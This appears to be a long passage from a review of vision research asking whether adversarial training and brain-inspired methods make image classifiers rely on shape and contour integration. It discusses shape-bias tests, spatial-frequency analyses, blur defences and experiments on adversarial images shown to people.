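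A high score under attack needs checking, because the attack may have failed. After "free" training, a network that received only edges scored 67.9% on clean images and 67.8% under an attack with a budget of 8/255, which would make it the most robust network in the comparison. When an attack of that size does almost no damage, it has more likely failed to find useful gradients. That explanation is more plausible here because PGD cut the accuracy of a similar edge-only network, trained with standard adversarial training, from 53.7% to 31.5%.

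Except for recomputed edges with PGD training, the shape methods added between 0.3 and 1.6 points. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training alone raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 42%. The shape methods may have added so little because adversarial training could already be reducing the network's use of texture.

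## Does training a network against attack make it use shape?

Adversarial training makes networks choose shape over texture much more often when the two conflict. This seems to happen partly because the networks ignore faint surface detail and partly because they recognize large, bold forms better. The most direct test of whether these networks rely more on how an object's parts are arranged found no improvement, and tests of contour grouping are missing.

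### Repainted, saturated and shuffled photographs

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared 11 ResNet-18s on each of three datasets. Nine had adversarial training with different attacks and budgets, and one had ordinary training. The last was an "underfit" network, trained on clean images but only about as accurate as some of the adversarially trained ones. This control is useful because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and a less accurate network may do badly on altered images whatever cues it uses.

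The researchers tested the networks on repainted photographs and on photographs cut into shuffled tiles. They also saturated the photographs, which pushes every pixel towards black or white. For a brightness v between 0 and 1 and a saturation level p, the new brightness is

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

Level 2 changes nothing. At level 1,024, a slightly light grey of 0.6 becomes 0.998, so most of the shading within surfaces disappears but strong contours remain.

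The table gives results for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. The last five rows count only photographs that the network classified correctly before the alteration.

| | Ordinary | Underfit | Adversarial, 1/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% | 66.4% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 31.2% |
| Repainted | 16.8% | 9.8% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
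| Saturated, level 1,024 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 34.8% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 tiles | 84.8% | 75.6% | 78.1% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 tiles | 51.5% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 20.1% |
| Shuffled, 8 × 8 tiles | 10.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 7.7% |

The adversarially trained networks did much better on saturated photographs, but the underfit network did not, so lower clean accuracy cannot explain the gain. The improvement on repainted photographs was smaller and did not rise with robust accuracy. The network trained at 1/255 did slightly better on them than the one trained at 8/255, although attacks at 8/255 fooled the 1/255 network almost every time. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, training at 1/255 raised accuracy on repainted images from 7.3% to 18.3% but left robust accuracy at 0.2%. Handling changes in texture better is evidently not enough for a network to withstand an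 attack at 8/255.

Shuffling is the most useful of these tests for contour integration because it destroys the global arrangement but leaves the contents of each tile intact. A network that had only switched from texture to small, bold features such as eyes should still do fairly well. But with a four-by-four grid, the network trained at 8/255 scored 31 points lower than the ordinary network. The underfit network scored 18 points lower, so more than half of the difference may have nothing to do with shape. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the underfit network scored almost the same as the ordinary one (23.6% and 24.9%), while the network trained at 8/255 scored 16.1%. Strong adversarial training seems to make a network depend more on something that shuffling damages.

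Shuffling an image's tiles could lower a network's accuracy even if the network doesn't use the outline of the whole object. The tiles in a four-by-four grid are 56 pixels wide, so shuffling cuts up any wider feature, including a broad patch of colour or a thick piece of contour. The false edges where tiles meet might also reduce the accuracy of a network that relies on bold edges more than that of one that relies on fine texture.

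Zhang and Zhu also mapped which pixels most affected each network's answer, averaging the gradient over 100 noisy copies of an image. The maps for adversarially trained networks mostly followed the objects' contours, while those for ordinary networks were scattered. This shows that edges affect the adversarially trained networks' answers, but a network that detected each piece of edge separately and added up the results could produce the same map.

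Not every kind of adversarial training produces contour-like maps. A network trained against small geometric warps had a very different map from the one trained with PGD, and it was no more robust to PGD than an ordinary network.

### Silhouettes and edge drawings

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, repeated the comparison on full ImageNet with three architectures. Their adversarial training used perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3. In each cell of the table, the first number is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training. All figures except shape bias are accuracies on altered versions of photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

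| | Shape bias | Shuffled tiles | Repainted | Black and white | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% → 65.3% | 34.6% → 16.9% | 6.3% → 9.1% | 20.1% → 35.3% | 7.7% → 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% → 65.6% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 10.2% → 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% → 70.4% | 58.0% → 34.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

The change in shape bias is large and consistent, but the other gains vary. Chen and colleagues write that the adversarially trained networks did better on all three kinds of textureless image, but GoogLeNet did slightly worse on the repainted ones. On the common corruptions in ImageNet-C, AlexNet improved from 35.1% to 44.9%, but ResNet-50 fell from 56.9% to 48.8% and GoogLeNet from 58.3% to 38.8%.

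Shape bias rose partly because the networks gave more shape answers, not only because they gave fewer texture answers. Each network's answer matched either the shape or the texture on 669 to 877 of the 1,200 cue-conflict images. Even if ResNet-50's total fell from 877 to 669 after adversarial training, its shape answers would still have risen from about 195 to 471.

The most informative comparison with people is *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023), which tested publicly available networks, including transformers, on 17 kinds of altered image. The results below are for ResNet-50, again with a Euclidean budget of 3. For cue-conflict images, accuracy means the share of answers that match the shape.

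| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 75.8% | 62.8% | – |
| Cue-conflict images | 17.4% | 44.0% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 75.3% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 91.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 66.1% |

The network became more accurate on silhouettes even as it became less accurate on photographs, which is good evidence that it improved at recognising some kinds of shape. But its accuracy barely changed on edge drawings, which also show the outline. A silhouette is a large area of solid dark and an edge drawing consists of thin lines, so the network may have become better at using large, solid forms without becoming better at following contours.

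Not every network followed this pattern. ResNet-18's accuracy on edge drawings rose from 18.1% to 27.5%, while that of XCiT-S12, a small transformer, fell from 37.5% to 31.9% after training with a budget of 4/255. The transformer's shape answers on cue-conflict images rose from 25.6% to 46.8%, almost as much as ResNet-50's, but its accuracy on silhouettes rose by only two points. Most of its shift on the cue-conflict test therefore seems to reflect weaker use of texture.

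### How robust training can favour shape without grouping

The linear classifier described earlier shows why adversarial training would have this effect. Suppose its cues all point to the correct answer, with cᵢ for the contrast of pixel i and wᵢ for its weight. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε reduces the score to

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,(c_i - \epsilon)$$

Under attack, a pixel whose contrast is below ε lowers the score, so the classifier does better by ignoring it. In the earlier example, the faint texture had a signal of 2 and the bold contour had a signal of 5. Using the texture as well as the contour raises the score on clean images from 5 to 7, so ordinary training favors keeping it. Under an attack of 8/255, the texture instead lowers the score from about 4.7 to about 3.5, and adversarial training therefore favors dropping it.

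This classifier would now rely on the contour instead of the texture, but it would still process each pixel of the contour separately. Its score would stay the same if the pieces of the contour were scattered across the image and its weights moved with them. Linking the pieces wouldn't raise the score, and a bold spot or stripe could raise it as much as a bold outline.

Cue-conflict images can mislead even when researchers count shape answers directly. Suppose an image shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and the evidence for "elephant" from the skin is 3 while the evidence for "cat" from the outline is 2. If training cuts the evidence from the skin to 1, the answer changes from "elephant" to "cat", although the network is no better at recognising cats by their outlines. Researchers need images that contain only shape to test whether that ability has improved.

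The drop in accuracy on low-contrast photographs is strong evidence that adversarial training suppresses faint cues, because reducing contrast keeps shape and texture but makes both fainter. People handled these images better than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose accuracy was less than half the ordinary network's. Zhang and Zhu's results with filtered Caltech-256 photographs also fit this account. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 15.8% to 71.1% when fine detail was removed, but lowered it from 16.5% to 3.6% when only fine detail was kept.

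Chen and colleagues found that the filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet became smoother after adversarial training, meaning that neighbouring weights differed less. Smooth filters average out fine patterns, and AlexNet's first layer became less responsive to added noise. But ResNet-50's filters became slightly rougher on average (from 18.4 to 20.0 on the measure used), even though its shape bias increased the most. Smoother filters may help increase shape bias, but they do not seem to be necessary.

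The researchers also used Network Dissection, which labels a unit by comparing the image areas it responds to with areas people have marked as a particular object, part, colour or texture. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. This is surprising in a network that is supposed to have come to rely more on shape.

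Part of the explanation may be that "texture" detectors also respond to local shape. Chen and colleagues describe an AlexNet unit labelled "spiralled", a texture, that responds to circular patterns, including wheels and clocks. When they switched units off one at a time, they found that those labelled as texture detectors also mattered for shape answers. Network Dissection has no category for outlines, so it could miss units that join contours. Still, the changes it found suggest simpler local features rather than more elaborate combinations of them.

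### The challenge from REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s on their REFINED-BIAS images, which isolate shape or texture instead of making the two compete, as cue-conflict images do. Seven of the networks were trained with Euclidean budgets between 0.05 and 5, and five with per-pixel budgets between 0.5/255 and 8/255. The networks' preference for shape over texture differed significantly from an ordinary ResNet-50's on the cue-conflict images (p = 5.19 × 10⁻⁵) but not on the REFINED-BIAS images (p = 0.489).

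The table shows the ordinary network and seven of the others. Shape preference is one minus texture preference.

| Training budget | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean, 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.550 | 0.55 |
| Euclidean, 1 | 0.538 | 0.542 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean, 3 | 0.496 | 0.501 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean, 5 | 0.432 | 0.506 | 0.46 |
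| Per pixel, 0.5/255 | 0.607 | 0.539 | 0.53 |
| Per pixel, 4/255 | 0.501 | 0.514 | 0.49 |
| Per pixel, 8/255 | 0.531 | 0.504 | 0.51 |

Texture sensitivity was lower in all 12 adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary network, and shape sensitivity was lower in nine. The three with higher shape sensitivity were trained with small attack budgets. Shape sensitivity averaged 0.538 across the 12, compared with 0.564 for the ordinary network, and texture sensitivity averaged 0.528, compared with 0.569. The network trained with the largest Euclidean budget had the lowest shape sensitivity of all, whereas larger budgets should have produced the largest gains if adversarial training taught networks to use shape.

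These numbers are noisier than the p-value suggests. Raising the Euclidean budget from 0.05 to 0.1 cut shape sensitivity from 0.668 to 0.509, a larger change than most of the differences from the ordinarily trained network. Such a small increase in budget is unlikely to have that large an effect, so some of the variation probably comes from chance in training. The comparison also relies on a single ordinary network, which might be unusually sensitive or insensitive to shape. Several ordinary networks trained from different starting weights would give a much better baseline.

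The choice of images could also hide a real effect. The REFINED-BIAS shape images are white contours on a black background, much like the edge drawings on which adversarial training hardly helped ResNet-50. If these networks have become better at using large, solid forms, this test probably wouldn't show it. The texture images have a similar problem because they come from categories with distinctive surfaces, such as cheetahs and strawberries. A cheetah's spots are bold enough to survive most small perturbations, so adversarial training should suppress them less than it suppresses faint fur.

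Kim and colleagues' checks show that the result depends on the test. With less distinctive categories, the adversarially trained networks did differ significantly from the ordinary one (p = 0.006). They also differed with Burgert and colleagues' method, which removes one cue at a time from photographs (p = 2.04 × 10⁻⁶). These results make it hard to conclude that adversarial training leaves the use of cues unchanged, but they do not establish a shift towards shape, because a p-value does not give the direction of a difference.

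Kim and colleagues expected no shift because adversarial training is not designed to improve the perception of shape or texture, and they treat the lack of one as a sign that their test works. This reasoning is weak because a training method can change which cues a network uses without being designed to, and the better results on silhouettes are evidence that adversarial training does. The new test is still a useful correction to the older work, because the rise in shape bias from about 25% to 67% greatly overstates how much better these networks are at using shape.

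### Tests of arrangement and contour grouping

Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams come closest to testing what matters for contour integration, because success depends on the arrangement of the tiles. Networks adversarially trained against stronger attacks had a higher shape bias but not a higher configural shape score. An ordinary ResNet-50 does poorly on this test, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

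Adversarial training also lowers a network's overall accuracy, which might have cancelled out a modest gain in its use of arrangement. An underfit control like Zhang and Zhu's would help rule this out. Another suitable test comes from *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), in which observers have to tell an original image from versions whose global structure has been disrupted. People were correct more than 85% of the time, better than every network not trained for the task.

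Neither test requires an observer to bridge gaps in a contour. A brief search found no study of adversarially trained networks on fragmented outlines or contour-detection displays, though a longer search might find one. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* covers 1,038 networks, but its main analysis compares them by architecture, computation and dataset size, not by whether they had adversarial training, so it does not show whether such training helps networks bridge gaps.

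The experiment would be fairly easy to run, since ResNet-50s trained at a range of perturbation budgets are already public. Researchers could show them the fragmented objects, along with ladder-test versions whose segments lie at right angles to the contour. The fragments should also come in several thicknesses, because a network that ignores fine detail might fail to detect thin segments and so appear unable to join them.

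## Does spatial frequency explain both shape use and robustness?

Adversarial training makes networks ignore faint, fine detail. This change alone might make a network harder to fool and more likely to choose shape over texture, even without contour integration. Networks whose weak points lie in coarser detail tend to be more robust, which fits this explanation. But training networks to favour coarse detail raised robustness only modestly at best, and training them to favour the level of detail that people use most lowered it.

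### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image, in cycles per image. A cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe, so the finest pattern that fits in an image 224 pixels wide, with alternating light and dark pixels, has 112 cycles. A Fourier transform describes any photograph as a sum of smooth stripe patterns, or waves, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. If a panda fills the frame, waves with a few cycles carry the layout of its black and white areas, and waves with dozens of cycles carry its fur.

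*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) cites two findings that suggest fine detail might affect both shape use and robustness. People use higher spatial frequencies to tell textures apart, and adversarial perturbations generally have most of their power at high frequencies.

Fine detail might be easy to attack because it is weak in natural images, which have most of their power at low and middle frequencies. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) uses this distribution of power to explain why networks are sensitive to low frequencies. As a rough rule, a wave's strength is inversely proportional to its frequency, so a wave with 56 cycles is about an eighth as strong as one with 7. In the linear classifier described earlier, an attack can remove a share ε/c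 of a cue with contrast c. A cue made of the finer waves would therefore lose about eight times as large a share of its signal as one made of the coarser waves.

Frequency is a poor substitute for shape, however, because a sharp outline contains many frequencies and some textures, such as a cheetah's spots, are fairly coarse. Blur can also smear white dashes on a black background into a continuous line, so a network that used only coarse detail might close the gaps without linking any fragments. The striped Gabor patches used to test people would instead fade to grey, because their light and dark stripes roughly cancel. A shift towards low frequencies could therefore look like better contour integration on one test and worse on another.

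### The frequencies that people and networks use

Subramanian and colleagues measured which frequencies matter for recognition with critical band masking, a method that began in research on hearing:

1. Convert a photograph to greyscale and reduce its contrast to 20%.
2. Add random noise within one octave. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as 28 to 56 cycles.
3. Test several strengths of noise and find the one at which the observer names half the objects correctly.
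4. Do this for seven octaves, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles, and fit a bell curve to the results.

Noise does the most damage at the frequencies the observer depends on. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of σ octaves, its width at half its height is

$$\text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4} \approx 2.35\,\sigma$$

Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the photographs into 16 categories. People's band was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns. The networks' bands ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The highest frequency in the human band is twice the lowest. The ratio is about five for the narrowest network band and about 63 for the widest. Networks fail on images with very coarse or very fine noise that people can easily ignore.

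Networks with narrower bands had a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and 51% when combined with the band's centre and its peak sensitivity to noise. People had the narrowest band and the highest shape bias, which fits the trend. But the networks with the highest shape bias were mostly transformers and scaled-up convolutional networks, which differ from the others in many ways besides bandwidth.

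### Why adversarial training widens the band

Subramanian and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained with Euclidean budgets from 0 to 5. As robust accuracy rose, the networks' spatial-frequency band widened and moved further from the human one. If a narrow band protected networks, adversarial training should have made it narrower.

The three properties of the band accounted for 66% of the variation in robust accuracy among the adversarially trained networks. But the comparison involves only about ten networks, and three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation among that many by chance. The networks also share an architecture and differ mainly in their training budget, so anything that changes steadily with the budget will correlate with robust accuracy, whether or not it contributes to robustness.

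Across all 76 networks, bandwidth was not significantly related to robust accuracy. The attack had a budget of 0.1 per pixel (about 25/255), which is several times larger than usual and left most networks with very low scores.

The low contrast of the test images might explain the widening. Gavrikov and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 did badly on low-contrast images. A network that scores 90% without noise can lose 40 points before it reaches the 50% threshold, but one that scores 55% can lose only five, so mild noise at almost any frequency would be enough to bring it there. Its band would then look wide even if it mostly used a narrow range of frequencies. Setting the threshold relative to each network's accuracy without noise would help test this explanation.

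Other methods suggest that adversarially trained networks depend on coarser detail. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that they rely mainly on low frequencies. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found that units in robust networks prefer frequencies closer to those preferred by cells in monkey V1. These results are compatible with a wide band, because removing fine detail and adding noise to it are different tests. A network may recognise objects well without fine detail and still make errors when noise is added at those frequencies.

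Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing the band might make networks more robust, and said that further experiments were needed to test whether the relationship was causal.

### Networks guided by brain recordings

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, began with networks they had trained using neural guidance. A guided network learns to classify photographs while a second training goal pushes its last hidden layer to represent images as a region of the human visual cortex does. They trained networks on seven regions, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), a much later stage of processing.

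Networks guided by recordings from later brain regions withstood PGD attacks better. Random signals and brain recordings matched to the wrong images did not produce this benefit, so the content of the recordings seems to matter. This raises the question of what the networks learned from it.

To see which frequencies each network relied on, Shao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations with a budget of 4/255 and measured how much of their power fell in each frequency range. The idea is that an attack will spend its limited budget where the network is most sensitive. The table gives the significant correlations with robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls:

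| Cycles per image | Correlation between the attack's share of power and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

With a correlation of 0.98, ranking the networks by the human band's share gives almost the same order as ranking them by robustness. But the shares add up to 100%, so a network with a smaller share above 56 cycles must have a larger share elsewhere. The shares also come from the same kind of attack as the robustness score. They show the frequencies at which a network is easiest to fool, which may not be the ones it uses to recognise objects.

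Shao and colleagues also cite the study by Subramanian and colleagues as evidence that concentrating on the human band is associated with adversarial robustness. But in that study, the more robust of the adversarially trained networks had wider bands.

### Training networks to favour one band

To test cause and effect, Shao and colleagues trained new networks on images in which only certain frequencies were informative. They did this by scrambling phase, which is the position of a wave's light and dark stripes. An edge appears where many waves change from dark to light at the same place. For example, the sum

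$$\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots$$

has a sharp edge at x = 0 because every term rises there. If the finer waves slide sideways by random amounts, the edge breaks up into ripples, although each wave is as strong as before.

For each wave with phase φ, the researchers drew a random phase φ_r and mixed the two:

$$\varphi' = \arg\left(M e^{i\varphi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\varphi_r}\right)$$

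M is 1 for frequencies to keep, 0 for frequencies to scramble completely, and between 0 and 1 near the boundary. The image keeps the same power at every frequency, but only the chosen band still shows the object clearly.

Scrambling the other frequencies is more effective than filtering them out at discouraging a network from using them. In a linear classifier, the update to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weight for a wave that is always missing never changes. If the wave is present but meaningless, training pushes the weight towards zero.

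Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet categories, usually replacing 30% of the training images with scrambled versions for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. They trained each version five times and attacked it with PGD on unscrambled test photographs, at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

| Frequencies kept in the altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
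|---|---|
| Human band | Lower, especially with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, following one width of blur | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, following several widths of blur | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human band in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |

The training did shift the networks towards the intended frequencies, as measured by the attacks' power, so a failed manipulation does not explain the poor result for the human band.

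In the reverse experiment, the researchers scrambled only the human band. Robustness fell, but it fell further when they scrambled only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Information in the human band may therefore help, but it is not uniquely important. Some of the loss could also have occurred because the networks relied on finer detail in place of the missing information.

The evidence on low frequencies is less clear. The paper's results section reports slight gains for some networks, but its methods section says that all the biased networks were comparable to the ordinary ones or worse. For a fairer comparison with the guided networks, a supplementary experiment started from pretrained networks, as neural guidance does. One version of low-frequency training shifted the networks' reliance up to four times as far as guidance had, but only matched the robustness of the network guided by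 the lateral occipital area (LO).

The gain in robustness is not trivial, since LO comes sixth in the paper's list of seven regions. But guiding the network with LO hardly changed its use of low frequencies. If that small change were the main reason for the network's robustness, a much larger change should have produced a much larger benefit.

The experiment has two other limitations. The robustness score is based on raw accuracy under attack, so the score would also fall if scrambling made a network worse at recognising clean photographs. Training can also direct a network to a frequency band without teaching it which information in that band to use. Shao and colleagues suggest that the brain's robust features happen to lie in these bands, and that guidance teaches the features themselves. In support of this, the networks trained on scrambled images were hardly more similar to the brain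 than ordinary networks.

### Blur as a defence

Earlier evidence linking robustness to low frequencies had looked stronger. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) studied two networks trained with neural recordings from animals. One learned to treat pairs of images as similar when they evoked similar responses in mouse V1, and the other learned to predict the responses of cells in monkey V1.

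They tested the networks on hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. The crossover is the dividing frequency at which a network is equally likely to choose either object, expressed as a fraction of the highest frequency in the image. A lower crossover means the network needs fewer low frequencies to recognise the object shown by those frequencies.

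| | Average smallest successful perturbation | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-18, mouse V1 | 3.09/255 | 0.371 |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 0.426 |
| VGG-19, monkey V1 | 2.64/255 | 0.376 |

The attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so these sizes are not directly comparable with the perturbation limits in most other tests.

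The low-frequency explanation fits the mouse result well but the monkey result less well. In the monkey result, the perturbation needed to fool the VGG-19 grew by 37%, but its frequencies hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 encodes other robust features. Mouse vision is also much coarser than monkey vision. At the image sizes used in the recordings, mouse V1 cells preferred about 2.7 cycles per image and monkey V1 cells about 16.3.

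Li and colleagues then put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave with f cycles per pixel by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

On CIFAR10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, a blur of 1.5 pixels keeps 84% of the amplitude of a wave with 2 cycles across the image, 50% with 4 cycles and only 6% with 8 cycles. Because the blur removes most fine detail, an attacker can achieve little by changing it. Attackers had to use larger perturbations to fool the network with the blur than to fool ordinary networks, and it still classified about 90% of clean images correctly.

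Shao and colleagues object that a blur layer like this also changes the gradients an attack follows. The concern is reasonable, but severe gradient masking seems unlikely because gradients can be computed exactly through a blur, and Li and colleagues used two kinds of attack and kept the smallest perturbation that worked.

*A Spectral Perspective* describes a network that relied on low frequencies but had no resistance to a 20-step PGD attack. An adversarially trained network also relied on low frequencies but resisted the attack. One way to reconcile this with the blur result is that a fixed blur removes most fine detail from every image, including detail added by an attacker. A network that has learned to recognise objects from coarse detail may still react to fine detail that an attacker adds.

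By contrast, accuracy on images with common corruptions was highest with a moderate amount of blur. On ImageNet, the two adversarially trained networks favoured low frequencies but did worse than an ordinary network on corrupted images, perhaps because their accuracy on clean images was already low.

### Training that starts with blurred images

Infants' vision starts out blurred and gradually sharpens, and some researchers think this helps people learn to use shape. Blurring only the early training images doesn't seem to be enough for a network. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, a network trained on images that progressed from blurred to sharp was no better at recognising very blurred images than one trained only on sharp images. A network trained on both kinds throughout beat people by about ten percentage points.

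*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023) found that training a network on a mix of blurred and sharp images let it recognise objects over a broader range of spatial frequencies. But this training does not reproduce the narrow band that people use.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, simulated vision from birth to age 25. Their images began blurred and nearly colourless, and the researchers also removed the weakest waves, because infants are poor at seeing faint contrast. At age t in months, they deleted every wave whose power was below

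$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

P_max is the power of the strongest wave, C_t is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are constants. For example, with β = 0.0001 and a sensitivity of zero, the image would lose every wave less than a hundredth as strong as the strongest.

One version of this training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. Another reached 0.70 with slightly better accuracy on ordinary photographs than normal training (65.0% compared with 63.0%). The researchers also simulated parts of infant vision separately:

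| Simulated limitation | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and weak colour vision | 0.44 |
| Poor contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Removing faint waves had a much larger effect than blurring, and it also contributed the most to robustness. This fits the linear account, in which a cue is easy to attack because its contrast is low. Fine detail may be vulnerable largely because it tends to be faint.

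The paper's evidence for adversarial robustness is much weaker than its evidence for shape use. Accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%, but the perturbation budget was 0.001, about a quarter of one intensity level in an 8-bit image and a sixteenth of the common budget of 4/255. Rounding the attacked image to 8-bit values would erase the perturbation. The paper describes random noise as a "black-box attack", but the noise results measure robustness to common corruptions.

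Another test, which is closer to grouping, uses scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape, such as a bird made of buildings. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, compared with 36.2% for one given developmental training. The developmentally trained network may have learned to combine distant parts of a scene, or it may have detected a coarse pattern of light and dark without linking the parts.

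Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks without labels on videos that went from blurred to sharp and from grey to colour. Reversing or shuffling the stages increased errors on corrupted images. The main experiments tested corruptions and shape use, not adversarial attacks, and the results for shape were mixed. A ResNet that started with these stages and then trained normally had a higher shape bias than one with standard training (45.1% compared with 41.1%), but lower accuracy on silhouettes (41.1% compared with 54.4%). Both tests covered only three categories.

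Blurring test images can raise a network's shape bias without any training. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images for a version of CLIP that already had a shape bias of 0.60. Shape bias rose steadily with the amount of blur, and at a blur of 2.5 pixels the network's error consistency with people also rose, from 0.28 to 0.37. Shape bias increased because the blur removed much of the competing texture. The network had not changed, so it could not have become better at processing shape.

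Wolff and colleagues point out that the human eye and early visual system also filter out fine detail, particularly when an image appears only briefly. Part of the difference in shape bias between people and networks may therefore come from how much fine detail reaches them rather than from how they group contours.

### What the failed intervention means for contour integration

Reliance on the human spatial-frequency band had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness, but a direct test did not support a causal link. Neural guidance changes many properties of a network at once, so a property can change alongside robustness without causing it. The evidence for contour integration is even weaker, because the correlation Lonnqvist and colleagues reported concerns robustness to common corruptions and may largely reflect accuracy on clean images.

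Shao and colleagues' experiment is a good model for testing contour integration. Researchers could train networks to join fragments, some weakly and some strongly, confirm that the training worked, and measure robust accuracy. They could then disrupt the networks' ability to join fragments and see whether robust accuracy falls.

A positive result would need a control for frequency and contrast. Pictures made of bold white fragments differ from photographs in both, and either difference could affect robustness even if the network learned nothing about contours. A second network could train on ladder versions of the same pictures. Their fragments have the same size and contrast and nearly the same frequencies, but do not line up. If the network trained on aligned fragments were more robust than the one trained on ladders, the gain would be much harder to attribute to spatial frequency.

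## Do contour-integration layers and other brain-inspired mechanisms increase robustness?

Some brain-inspired mechanisms make networks harder to fool with very small perturbations, but there is no good evidence that contour integration is one of them. In *Guarding Against Adversarial Attacks using Biologically Inspired Contour Integration*, Khan, Wong and Tripp added a contour-integration layer to AlexNet and attacked the modified network. The layer lowered the attacks' success rate by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Mechanisms modeled on other parts of the visual system have produced larger gains, but those gains depend mostly on random noise or uneven sampling, and they shrink or vanish at the usual perturbation sizes.

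The argument for copying the brain is that biological vision resists adversarial attacks. Experiments on people and monkeys only partly support this.

### Can adversarial perturbations fool people?

Because an attacker cannot compute the gradient of a brain, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, in the hope that they would also fool people (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*). They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the image away from the point of gaze, as the eye does. The perturbations were limited to 32/255, which is four times the common limit of 8/255 and large enough for people to notice.

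Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and chose between two categories such as "cat" and "dog". They made more errors when the perturbation pointed to the wrong category. Two controls helped to rule out the possibility that the perturbation merely made the picture harder to see:

- The researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. It was just as strong but no longer matched the picture, and people made fewer errors.
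- They showed pictures that belonged to neither category, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People forced to choose between "cat" and "dog" picked the attacker's target more than half the time.

With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Lateral and top-down connections, which need time to act, may protect people. Or people may remain vulnerable, but to different perturbations from those that fool feedforward networks. The first explanation would support a role for contour integration, which seems to use the same connections, but the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

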